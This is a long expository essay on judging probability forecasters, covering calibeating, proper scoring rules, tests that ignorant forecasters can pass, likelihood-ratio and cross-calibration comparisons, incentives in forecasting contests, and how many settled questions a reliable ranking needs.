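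But a correction made in retrospect uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were made, and it can greatly overstate a forecaster's skill. If someone never gives the same probability twice, each group contains only one question, so its frequency is either 0% or 100% and the corrected score is zero, which is perfect.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart show that the judge can make the correction as it goes along. Each time the expert says 99%, the judge looks up how often events happened on the *previous* occasions when the expert said 99%, and uses that frequency as the corrected forecast. When a forecast appears for the first time, the judge may use any number. "Calibeating" is their word for beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least its miscalibration penalty, so that only the refinement score is left. With k different forecast values and t questions, they prove that

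corrected Brier score − refinement score ≤ k(ln t + 1)/t.

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero because a group's past frequency changes less as the group grows. Using the past frequency instead of the final one adds at most 1/i to the total score on the i-th question in a group, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only as fast as a logarithm. The overconfident expert uses two forecast values, so the bound is 0.025 after 600 questions and 0.003 after 6,000. In practice, using past frequencies should add less than the bound. If the judge starts each group at 50%, the expert's expected corrected score over 600 questions is about 0.164.

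The guarantee needs no assumption about the events. It holds even if the climate changes halfway through or an opponent picks both the forecasts and the outcomes to make the method fail. But it has several limits.

First, it needs forecasters to use the same forecast values repeatedly. With fifty different values over 600 questions, the bound is larger than C's score of 0.25, so it gives no useful guarantee. The judge can round the forecasts into fewer groups, but this loses any information in the finer distinctions.

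Second, the correction treats all forecasts with the same stated probability alike. If the expert says 99% about both elections and wars, but is right 95% of the time about elections and 65% of the time about wars, the judge will correct both forecasts to the same number between 65% and 95%. The judge could keep separate records for the two subjects, since Foster and Hart's method works with any way of sorting the questions, but more groups again weaken the guarantee.

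Third, the guarantee doesn't hold for every proper score. Foster and Hart prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the simple method works for all scores that change smoothly enough with the forecast, but they also show that it can fail for a single decision, such as whether to cover a crop against frost. Suppose that dry and frosty nights alternate, starting with a dry one, and that the forecaster says the same thing every night. The past frequency of frost is then 50% before each dry night and below 50% before each frosty one. A farmer who covers the crop when that frequency is at least 50% will cover it on every dry night and on no frosty one. Foster and Hart's more complicated method, which uses randomisation, works for every bounded proper score.

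The log score is unbounded. After one question in a group, the past frequency is 0% or 100%, so the next outcome may make the score infinite. The judge can avoid this by starting each group's count with one imaginary event that happened and one that didn't. The expert's expected log score over 600 questions is then about 0.51, much better than B's 0.673.

### Using both forecasters

Recalibration doesn't improve P's and Q's forecasts, which are already calibrated. But the judge can track how often events happen for each pair of forecasts from P and Q, and use those frequencies as a combined forecast. Suppose P's clue is just as good on the questions Q knows nothing about as on the rest. The combined forecaster then gets a Brier score of 0.181 and a log score of 0.525, better than P and Q on both. It knows everything that either of their forecasts reveals, so information is nested again and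 the two scores have to agree that it is better than either of them.

Foster and Hart extend their guarantee to several forecasters in this way. They add in a later note that the result is at least as good as the best weighted average of the forecasts, and sometimes much better. For example, DeGroot's two experts only ever said 25% or 75%, and the outcome depended on whether they agreed. No weighted average of their forecasts can reflect this, but a judge who keeps a record of the four possible pairs of forecasts will soon notice it.

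### Whether there is a right score

If P does better on one proper scoring rule and Q on another, a sceptic can object that there is no fact about which forecaster is better, so the judge's ranking reflects only its preference among scoring rules.

The usual reply is that anyone with a decision to make can choose a score based on that decision rather than on taste. A farmer with 50-euro covers should use P and a farmer with 10-euro covers should use Q, and neither needs to care that the other disagrees. Since every decision problem generates a proper score, the judge's own decisions determine the weights. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* takes this view. It describes disagreement between scores about imperfect forecasters as unsurprising and says there is no alternative to choosing a score that suits the application.

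This reply is convincing for the farmer, but weaker for a judge who ranks forecasters on behalf of many people or doesn't yet know how the forecasts will be used. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) distinguishes a decision-maker who knows how much loss bad forecasts cause from one who only wants a tool for ranking, and treats the best choice of score as an open problem.

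Even the farmer should spread the weights over all the thresholds he might plausibly face, rather than score forecasters only at his present one. Scoring only at 30 euros doesn't let him distinguish B from C, and that difference would matter to him if the price of covers rose to 45.

The judge should choose a score before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick a winner first and then find a score that supports that choice. It should also tell the forecasters which score it will use. Patton argues for this because the best way to fit an imperfect model depends on the score, so a forecaster with such a model has no single best forecast to report. He also warns against averaging several scores as a compromise, because the average can hide a real advantage on the score that matters.

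A judge without a particular decision in mind can still give a partial ranking. It can put A above B and B above C, because no proper score reverses either comparison, and leave P and Q unranked. With real data, it would also need to know whether an apparent lead across all thresholds could be due to chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) presents tests for comparisons of this kind, including those in Murphy diagrams.

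A disagreement between scores is also evidence about what the forecasters know. If two scores still rank a pair of forecasters differently after the judge has recalibrated their forecasts, and there are enough questions to rule out luck, then one of the theorem's first two premises must be false. Either each forecaster knows something the other doesn't, or one of them isn't making full use of what it knows. In both cases the judge may lose information by relying only on the forecaster it ranks first.

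## Forecasters who set out to pass the test

An overconfident expert who says 99% believes the event is 99% likely, whereas a strategic forecaster says whatever will do best on the test. The strategic forecaster may know nothing and want to pass for an expert, or it may know a lot and care about something other than its expected score.

C can pass a calibration test by always saying 50% because the base rate is so simple. Unfortunately, a forecaster who doesn't know the base rate, or who faces a changing climate, can pass too.

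### Calibration without knowledge

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) describe forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature picks a sequence of wet and dry days, the forecaster picks a method, and the forecaster wins if its stated probabilities end up close to the actual frequencies. They proved that the forecaster can win on every sequence, but only if it is allowed to randomise, because every fixed method does badly on some sequence.

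*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) shows with an example why a fixed forecasting method fails. Suppose it rains on exactly the days when the forecaster puts the chance of rain below 50%. Then it always rains when the forecast is 30% and never when it is 70%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 30% and 60%, this rule no longer works, because the weather can't depend on how the coin will land.

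It is less obvious that randomising is enough to win. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, sets out a short proof that he found in 1995:

1. Imagine that an opponent, the "rainmaker", chooses the weather. The rainmaker remembers all past weather and forecasts, and may also randomise.
2. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed list of values, and announce that. Over many days the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
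3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, if each player has finitely many strategies and may randomise among them, some single randomised strategy must then do as well against all of the rainmaker's strategies.
4. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the weather.

Step 3 is valid here only because the game is finite and the players can randomise. The same kind of inference fails in general, since, as Hart points out, every child has a mother but there is no mother of all children. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

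The proof also shows how many days the forecaster needs. If the forecaster uses the ten values 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, the expected average gap between forecast and frequency is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days. With N values, the gap is at most 1/N after N³ days. Hart's argument shows only that a suitable strategy exists, but other researchers have found explicit strategies, some of them very simple.

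This trick does not produce a good Brier score. In the running example, past outcomes don't help predict the next one, so a forecaster without a signal has an expected score of at least 0.25 however it randomises, compared with A's 0.16. Foster and Hart conclude that judges should use the Brier score rather than calibration to test expertise. This is good advice for comparing forecasters, but a judge with only one forecaster doesn't know what score to expect from an expert.

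### Testing one forecaster alone

With only one forecaster, the judge might look for a better pass-or-fail test. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a weak test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by keeping a running total of its forecasts and another of the wet days. It forecasts 50% when the totals are equal, 100% when the forecast total is lower, and 0% when the forecast total is higher. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so the forecaster passes, even though this is a terrible way to forecast. From the second day on, it is just predicting yesterday's weather with complete certainty.

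The judge could obviously do better than that. It could check calibration separately for Mondays, for days after rain, and so on. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no such improvement helps if the forecaster knows the test and two conditions hold:

- the test is unlikely to fail a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, whatever those are;
- a decision to fail a forecaster depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts it has actually made.

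If a truthful forecaster passes the test with a probability of at least 95%, an ignorant one can randomise its forecasts to pass with a probability as close to 95% as it likes, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Sandroni proved a general result of this kind in 2003. More data doesn't help the judge, because Shmaya showed in 2008 that the result still holds when the test uses an infinite record of forecasts and outcomes, provided that the test satisfies a mild technical condition.

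The minimax theorem again explains why. Under the first condition, the forecaster has a good reply to any process that could produce the weather, which is to report that process's true probabilities. The theorem then guarantees that one randomised strategy works against every process. So an ignorant forecaster can pass because the judge has promised to pass every real expert.

Suppose the judge breaks that promise and demands a Brier score below 0.20. An ignorant forecaster would then fail on a series of coin tosses, but so would a forecaster who correctly said 50% each time. The judge can't tell whether a bad score is due to ignorance or to events that nobody could have predicted.

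The other option is to drop the second condition. The judge could demand a complete theory before the first day, stating the chance of rain after every possible history, including histories that will never happen. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, proved that some test of complete theories passes the true one with probability 1 and cannot be gamed. No matter how a forecaster randomises among theories, it is certain to fail on infinitely many sequences. Their proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test that does not rely on this hypothesis.

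Dekel and Feinberg's tests check whether the data have a feature that is certain if the theory is true and that very few other theories would produce. If the theory is that every day has an independent 30% chance of rain, the judge can check whether the long-run frequency of rain is 30%. But "very few" has a topological meaning here, which has little to do with probability. For example, the sequences in which exactly half of all days are wet in the long run are "few" in this sense, yet tossing a fair coin to decide each day's weather is certain to produce one.

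Complete theories are also very long. One that covers twenty days of wet or dry weather contains 1,048,575 forecasts. A statistical model that calculates each forecast from the past record would qualify as a complete theory, but a meteorologist who looks at the charts every morning could not write one down.

A judge could instead make assumptions about the weather. If it knew that every day had the same independent chance of rain, it could compare the forecast with the long-run frequency. But as Olszewski and Sandroni point out, the judge could then learn that chance from the data without the forecaster's help. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, gives the judge prior beliefs about the possible processes and allows it to fail some real experts. His test fails them when the judge would quickly have learned the true probabilities by itself, which seems tolerable.

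### Why a second forecaster helps

The judge has a much better chance if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. In the running example, the events look like coin tosses to anyone without A's signal, and C's 50% describes them correctly, so a fair test has to pass C when C is tested alone. Once A joins, the judge can see that C lacked relevant information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) explain the general result with an example in *Comparative Testing of Experts*. If the chance of rain is equally likely to be set at 80% or 20%, the overall chance is 50% for a lone forecaster, and a forecast of 50% is correct. It is no longer correct when another forecaster knows which of the two chances was picked.

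The judge can compare forecasters by their log scores. For each question, let a be the probability that A gave to what actually happened, and b the probability that a rival gave to it. After n questions, the *likelihood ratio* is

L = (b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ) / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

It measures how probable the whole record was according to the rival, relative to how probable it was according to A. Taking logarithms turns the two products into total log scores:

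ln L = A's total log score − the rival's total log score.

The rival is therefore ahead when L is above 1.

Now suppose that A reports the true probability of each event given the entire history, including all of the rival's forecasts up to and including the one for the current question. Say that A gives the event probability p and the rival gives it q. If the event happens, which has probability p, L is multiplied by q/p. If it doesn't, L is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p). On average, L is multiplied by

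p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

For example, if A says 80% and B says 60%, L is multiplied by 0.75 with probability 0.8 and by 2 with probability 0.2, and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The average is 1 whatever the rival says. (If A says 0% or 100%, the average may be lower than 1, which only makes things harder for the rival.)

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, interpret martingales of this kind as a gambler's wealth. Here, the rival starts with 1 euro and bets on every question at A's odds. Those odds are fair because A's probabilities are true, so no betting system can give the rival an expected profit.

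Suppose the gambler will stop on reaching 20 euros, or after n questions if that never happens. Its expected wealth on stopping is at most 1 euro. If r is the probability of reaching 20 euros, that possibility alone contributes at least 20r to the expected wealth, and the other possibilities can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

20r ≤ 1, so r ≤ 5%.

This is true for every n, so the chance that a given rival *ever* leads A by a factor of k is at most 1/k, which is known as Ville's inequality. For example, the chance of ever leading by a factor of 20, or about 3.0 in total log score (ln 20 ≈ 3.0), is at most 5%.

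Because the bound covers the whole contest, the judge can check the scores after every question and stop at any time. It should require a larger lead when there are many rivals, since each has its own chance of getting lucky. With ten rivals, it should wait for a lead of a factor of 200, or about 5.3 in log score, to keep the total chance of error at 5%.

The rival can use any strategy. Suppose the events are fair coin tosses, A says 50% each time, and the rival guesses each outcome by saying 0% or 100%. If the rival's first five guesses are right, its likelihood is 32 times A's, but the chance of that is 1 in 32. A single wrong guess permanently reduces its likelihood to zero.

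The result depends on A having taken into account everything in the rival's forecasts. A meets this condition against B, because B's copy of the signal contains nothing relevant that A doesn't already know. P and Q from the earlier example each know something the other doesn't, so neither meets it against the other. If Q says 0% because it knows the answer is no, and P says 70%, then P's 70% isn't the true probability given Q's forecast, and the bets aren't fair.

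### Three ways to compare forecasters

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test uses the likelihood ratio directly. The judge starts by treating the two forecasters as equally likely to be the informed one, updates on the outcomes, and picks whichever is then more likely to be informed. A likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability that a forecaster is the informed one from 50% to about 95%. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that the test can achieve any desired precision after some fixed number of questions, even if the judge knows nothing about the true process. An ignorant forecaster can avoid losing only by giving forecasts close to the informed one's on all but a limited number of questions, and the judge would then be little worse off for choosing it.

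Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, instead extend the calibration test. Their *cross-calibration* test sorts the questions by what all the forecasters said together. If one forecaster repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% when another says 30%, the frequency on those occasions cannot match both. Over 600 questions, the expected results for A and B are:

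| A says | B says | Questions | Events that happen | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

A is right in every row and B in none, although each is perfectly calibrated when the judge checks them separately. So this test would fail B, who is honest and has real information, along with any charlatan. Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes with probability 1 whatever the others do, and that an ignorant one fails unless the true process belongs to a set that is "small" in Dekel and Feinberg's sense.

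Cross-calibration can also show that no forecaster knows everything. When P says 70% and Q says 100%, the event always happens, so P fails. When P says 70% and Q says 50%, the event happens 70% of the time if P's clue is equally good on those questions, so Q fails too. But the number of groups grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Three forecasters with ten possible forecasts each can produce a thousand combinations, and the judge may need many questions before each group has enough. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Feinberg and Stewart do not give a fixed limit on how long the test may take.

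Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, start from the properties that a test for comparing forecasters should have. It should be anonymous, meaning it ignores who made which forecasts. It should be error-free, meaning that when one forecaster has the true model, it never ranks the other as better. It should also be "reasonable", meaning that if something happens that one forecaster considered possible and the other gave zero probability, the test must have some chance of ranking the first as better.

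They prove that essentially only one test has all three properties, a test based on the likelihood ratio over an infinite series of questions. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test isn't error-free, because an ignorant forecaster may be ahead by luck when the contest ends. A comparison based on cross-calibration isn't reasonable, because long-run frequencies hardly change when an event that someone called impossible happens once.

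A test that never makes an error must sometimes give no verdict. If two forecasters differ on the first ten questions and agree on all later ones, even an infinite record may not show which was right about those ten. Kavaler and Smorodinsky accept that infinite tests are impractical and study them to better understand finite ones. For a judge with a limited number of questions, the 5% bound seems a more useful compromise.

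### When nobody is informed

All these guarantees about the winner assume that at least one forecaster in the contest knows the true probabilities. Someone will come first even if no one does. Suppose 32 forecasters each predict a different one of the 32 possible patterns of five coin tosses, giving every toss a probability of 0% or 100%. One of them will get every toss right and have a perfect score on any scoring rule.

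Feinberg and Stewart note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test cannot prevent this kind of manipulation when all the forecasters are strategic. But two ignorant forecasters cannot both pass a stricter version of cross-calibration, except on a "small" set of outcome sequences. One of them may still pass, and the guarantee holds only if they randomise independently, since otherwise they could act as a single forecaster.

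The judge could also enter C in the contest. If the events are coin tosses, C's forecasts are true, and the 5% bound applies to anyone who claims to beat them. The perfect guesser above leads C by a factor of only 32, while a judge with 32 entrants should demand a factor of 640. But this works only if past outcomes contain no pattern that anyone could pick up. If wet and dry days alternated, a forecaster could beat C easily without knowing any meteorology.

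### Prizes for coming first

A knowledgeable forecaster may also have a reason not to report what they know. Proper scores reward honesty if the forecaster wants the best expected score, but most real contests reward only those at the top (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*). The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference.

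Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters competing for a prize by predicting a single event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports 80%, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens. This raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%, but worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225.

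B could do something similar against A. In a one-question contest, an honest B beats A only when A's signal is wrong, which happens 20% of the time. If B replaces 60% and 40% with 100% and 0%, it wins whenever its own copy points to the correct answer, which happens 60% of the time. The judge would then usually rank B first because B exaggerated its confidence.

In a longer contest, this bluff can give B a lower chance of winning than honesty would. Over three questions, an honest B would have the better Brier score about 33% of the time, and a B that always said 100% or 0% only about 25%. But Witkowski and colleagues show that, with any number of forecasters and questions, misreporting raises a forecaster's chance of winning in some situations.

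Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was sensible, but it meant his entry was not simply his best estimate of the probabilities. Competitors who do this also spend time predicting each other that they could have spent predicting the events.

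Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can guarantee that honesty is strictly the best strategy. Given the outcomes and everyone else's forecasts, such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities. Some false report must therefore sometimes do as well as the truth.

Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and the Brier score, each forecaster's chance of winning is

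1/n + (1/n) × (average score of the others − own score).

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by minimising its own expected Brier score, which it does by being honest. The method works with any proper score that has upper and lower limits, which excludes the log score.

However, the lottery favours better forecasters only slightly. In a contest between A, B and C, A would have about a 36% chance of winning, and B and C about 32% each. Adding questions doesn't help if the judge averages these chances across questions and holds one draw.

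Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, in which the judge holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as forecasters don't think that information about one question bears on another.

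Over 600 questions, A would win about 217 lotteries, B 193 and C 190. The difference between A's wins and B's has a standard deviation of about 20, so A would finish ahead of B nearly nine times in ten. Ranking them by their average Brier scores would put A ahead practically every time, if they had forecast honestly. The lotteries therefore give the judge honest forecasts but a less reliable ranking. The judge can avoid this trade-off by paying every forecaster according to its score instead of awarding a prize, though Witkowski and colleagues say such payments are rare outside experiments.

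### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Forecasters may want to impress the judge even when there is no contest. Deb, Pai and Said studied this problem in *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (2018), with election forecasters in mind. In their model, a judge wants to hire only a good forecaster. The candidate privately receives new information over time about a single event, and may misreport it to seem more skilled. They found that the judge's best rule that doesn't randomise is to evaluate a single forecast made at a well-chosen time. If each revision counted, a forecaster might start to choose its revisions for the impression they make. The result is still surprising, because a judge would normally want to use every forecast it has.

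Analysts can also manage their reputations by choosing when to speak. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who knows how competent he is and decides when to make a prediction. In the model, earlier predictions are more credible and more informative. But any prediction hurts the analyst's reputation in the short run, and late ones hurt it more, while staying silent gradually improves it. A judge can remove this choice by requiring everyone to answer the same questions by the same deadline.

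### Scoring badly on purpose

The judge has much less protection against a forecaster that wants to look *less* informed than it is. For example, a racing tipster may keep his best information for his own bets, and a sales manager whose bonus depends on beating her forecasts may make them too low.

A forecaster who sets out to pass the test can always do so. Because A is sufficient for B, A can add noise to its forecasts until its record has the same statistics as B's. No test of the record could then distinguish A from B, even with unlimited data. A could also imitate C by forecasting 50% every time.

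Some forms of underperformance are easier to catch. If A said 20% whenever it believed 80%, and 80% whenever it believed 20%, its Brier score would be 0.52, far worse than C's. But the events it called unlikely would happen 80% of the time, and a judge who recalibrated the forecasts would recover all of A's information. A forecaster that wants to hide its knowledge therefore has to leave it out of its forecasts, because distorting it is not enough.

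A proper score discourages this only if the forecaster cares about its score, and the judge may not know whether it does.

A score can set a lower limit on what a forecaster knows, but not an upper limit. If A scores 0.16 over enough questions, it must have had information good enough to earn that score. A forecaster that scores 0.25 may know nothing, or it may know every answer and say 50% every time. When the judge ranks A above B, it learns that A knew something B's forecasts didn't reveal, but B may have known it too.

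## How many settled questions a ranking needs

A judge must average a forecaster's scores over enough questions to see what the forecaster knows. The number needed depends on how far apart the forecasters' expected scores are and how much the gap between their actual scores varies from one question to the next.

### Deriving the number

On each question, the judge subtracts A's Brier score from B's. The result, the *score gap*, is positive when A did better. It has expected value μ and variance σ². If the questions are independent, the average gap over n questions has expected value μ and standard deviation σ/√n, and is roughly normally distributed.

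Suppose the judge wants two things. If the forecasters are equally good, it should wrongly declare A better no more than 5% of the time. A normal quantity exceeds its mean by 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the judge should require an average gap of at least 1.645σ/√n. And if A really is better, the judge should find this out at least 80% of the time. For that, μ has to be a further 0.842 standard deviations above the required gap:

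μ ≥ (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n

n ≥ 6.2 × σ²/μ².

For A against B, there are four cases:

| Case | Probability | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| A and B lean the same way, and are right | 53.3% | +0.12 |
| A and B lean the same way, and are wrong | 13.3% | −0.28 |
| They lean opposite ways, and A is right | 26.7% | +0.32 |
| They lean opposite ways, and B is right | 6.7% | −0.48 |

The mean is 0.08, as before, and the variance is 0.0544, so the judge needs 6.2 × 0.0544/0.0064, or about 53 questions. This is for a one-sided test, which checks only whether A is better. If the judge doesn't know beforehand which forecaster to back, it should use 7.9 instead of 6.2, and needs about 67 questions.

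A ranking needs fewer questions when both forecasters answer the same ones. If A and B answered separate sets of questions of the same kind, the variances of their scores would add up to 0.0672, and the one-sided test would require about 65 questions each.

The judge can't calculate the variance in advance because it depends on the true probabilities. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an upper limit that depends only on the forecasts. If δ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between two forecasters' probabilities, the standard deviation of their average score gap over n questions is at most δ/√n. For forecasters who typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck.

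MacKay applied this to a contest he had won, run by the mathematics department at York, in which colleagues gave probabilities for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He had beaten a head of department, who was submitting the bookmakers' odds, by 0.002, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

### Large leads and small ones

The same calculation shows what happens as a forecaster's knowledge shrinks. Take a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% + d or 50% − d, and compare it with C, who says 50%. When the forecaster leans the right way, which happens with probability 0.5 + d, the gap is d − d². When it leans the wrong way, the gap is −d − d². The mean works out at d² and the variance at d²(1 − 4d²), so

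n = 6.2 × (1 − 4d²)/d².

| Forecaster says | d | Expected lead over C | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% (A) | 0.30 | 0.09 | 44 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 130 |
| 60% or 40% (B) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 590 |
| 54% or 46% | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 3,800 |

A judge needs many more settled questions to detect a small lead in knowledge than a large one. A season of the Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions, which is nearly enough to tell A from B. Telling B from C would take about twelve seasons, provided neither forecaster changed in that time.

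*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports a similar calculation for a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with prediction-market prices. It found that detecting a lead of 0.02 in Brier score with 80% probability takes about 350 settled questions, and that a lead of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Halving the lead quadruples the number if the variance of the gap stays the same. Against C, it only about doubles the number, because closer forecasts also make the gap less variable.

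A forecaster can win a contest without giving the judge good evidence that it is better. B beats C in about 76% of fifty-question contests and loses the rest. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random errors. One whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of fifty-question contests. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test detected the difference less than half the time.

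The obvious remedy is to ask more questions, and software can now write them and record the outcomes. Metaculus uses it to run a series of two-week contests for AI forecasters, with about 60 questions each. Ten contests would take five months and supply enough questions to separate B from C, though Metaculus expects the automation to make the results slightly noisier. The contests can also only cover events that happen within two weeks.

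### Rare events

Rare events are much worse. Suppose the true risk on every question is 1 in 1,000. One forecaster says so, and a rival says 1 in 10,000. The rival is wrong by a factor of ten, but its expected Brier score is worse by only

(0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000081.

The variance of the gap is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so the judge needs about 30,000 questions, and the event will happen in about 30 of them. In a contest of 100 questions, there is a 90% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the rival gets the better score.

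The log score needs fewer questions here, about 17,000 by the same formula, because it gives more weight to small probabilities. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, also found that the log score identified perfect forecasts faster than the Brier score in simulated matches. But for A against B, the log score needs about 60 questions, slightly more than the Brier score's 53.

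If the judge assumes that one of the two forecasters is right, it can count events instead of comparing scores. Over 3,000 questions, the probability of two or more events is 80% if the risk is 1 in 1,000 and 4% if it is 1 in 10,000. A judge who sides with the higher forecast after seeing two or more events therefore needs only a tenth as many questions to get the same reliability as it would from scores. But 3,000 questions is still a lot if the event is a bank failure or a reactor accident.

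The difference between two forecasters can matter even when 100 questions can't separate them. A reader of the Metaculus simulation doubted this, and the doubt is fair for forecasts near 50%, where someone who picks C over B usually gives up little. With rare events, though, the wrong choice can be expensive. Suppose an accident costs 10 million euros and a precaution costing 5,000 euros prevents it. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss without the precaution is 10,000 euros, so the precaution is worth taking. Anyone who believes a rival forecast of 1 in 10,000 will put the expected loss at 1,000 euros and do without. This mistake costs 5,000 euros each time on average, even though the difference in Brier score is less than a millionth.

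### Questions that share their luck

All these figures are for independent questions. Contests about world affairs tend to include several questions about the same war or election, and a forecaster who misjudges the war will probably get all the questions about it wrong.

What matters is whether the score gaps are correlated. Suppose the questions come in groups of m, and that any two gaps in a group have correlation ρ. The variance of the average gap is then larger by a factor of

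1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. Fifty questions are then worth about 17 independent ones, and the judge needs about 160 questions rather than 53 to tell A from B. In the worst case, with a correlation of 1, a group of five is worth one question.

The judge seldom knows ρ, so spreading the questions over unrelated subjects is safer. The judge can also give related questions less weight, as Metaculus does for some questions in its contests between AI forecasters.

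### Why the winner is often not the best

So far the judge has had only two forecasters to compare. When there are hundreds, the one who comes first may not be among the best, as Aldous (2019) showed by simulation in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*.

His contest had 300 contestants and 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. That amount ranged from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose errors were 5 points smaller than a rival's had roughly a 75% chance of the better score, and one whose errors were 10 points smaller had about a 90% chance. But the very best contestants never won the whole contest, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate.

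The best contestants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score, while the scores of mediocre contestants vary more. Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions whose true probability is always 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected score of 0.29, but with a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. Among hundreds of such people, a few will be very lucky, and the winning score will be about 0.23, which beats the perfect forecaster's.

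The result is weaker if no contestant is close to perfect. When Aldous gave the best contestant errors of 15 points and the worst 45, better contestants were again more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. He also points out that his contestants err independently, whereas real ones read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so luck separates them less. He quotes research on the Good Judgment Project in which the top performers of one year stayed accurate over hundreds of questions in later years, which luck wouldn't explain.

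That research also suggests that the judge can treat the first contest as a qualifying round and test the leaders again on new questions, where their earlier luck won't affect their scores.

If the judge has only one contest, it needs a stricter test. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% when comparing one contestant with 299 others, it should allow each comparison a risk of about 0.017%. This slightly more than triples the number of questions needed, so it would take about 170 questions to compare A with B. The bigger problem is that the leaders in a large field are usually close together. In a contest between 173 AI forecasters in spring 2026, Metaculus could not clearly separate any of the top ten after 297 questions.

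### Looking at the scores early

The formula for n assumes that the judge fixes the number of questions in advance and runs the test once. If the judge instead runs the test after every question and stops as soon as A passes, A is more likely to pass by luck. Even if A and B were equally good, A would be certain to pass eventually.

The likelihood-ratio bound allows the judge to stop at any time, but it requires one forecaster to know the true probabilities. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed tests that don't need this. A simple test of the same kind uses the earlier idea of a gambler's wealth. Start with 1 euro, and after each question multiply it by

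1 + (B's Brier score − A's Brier score).

The wealth can't become negative, because a Brier score is never above 1. If A has no expected lead on any question, the wealth isn't expected to grow, so as before, the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5%. The judge can therefore declare A better when the wealth reaches 20 euros. The questions needn't be independent, provided the judge settles each one before the forecasters answer the next.

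This freedom requires fewer extra questions than one might expect. With A and B as in the running example, the wealth reaches 20 euros after about 65 questions on average. For an 80% chance of a verdict, the judge should be ready to ask roughly 90 questions, compared with 53 for the test with a fixed number of questions.

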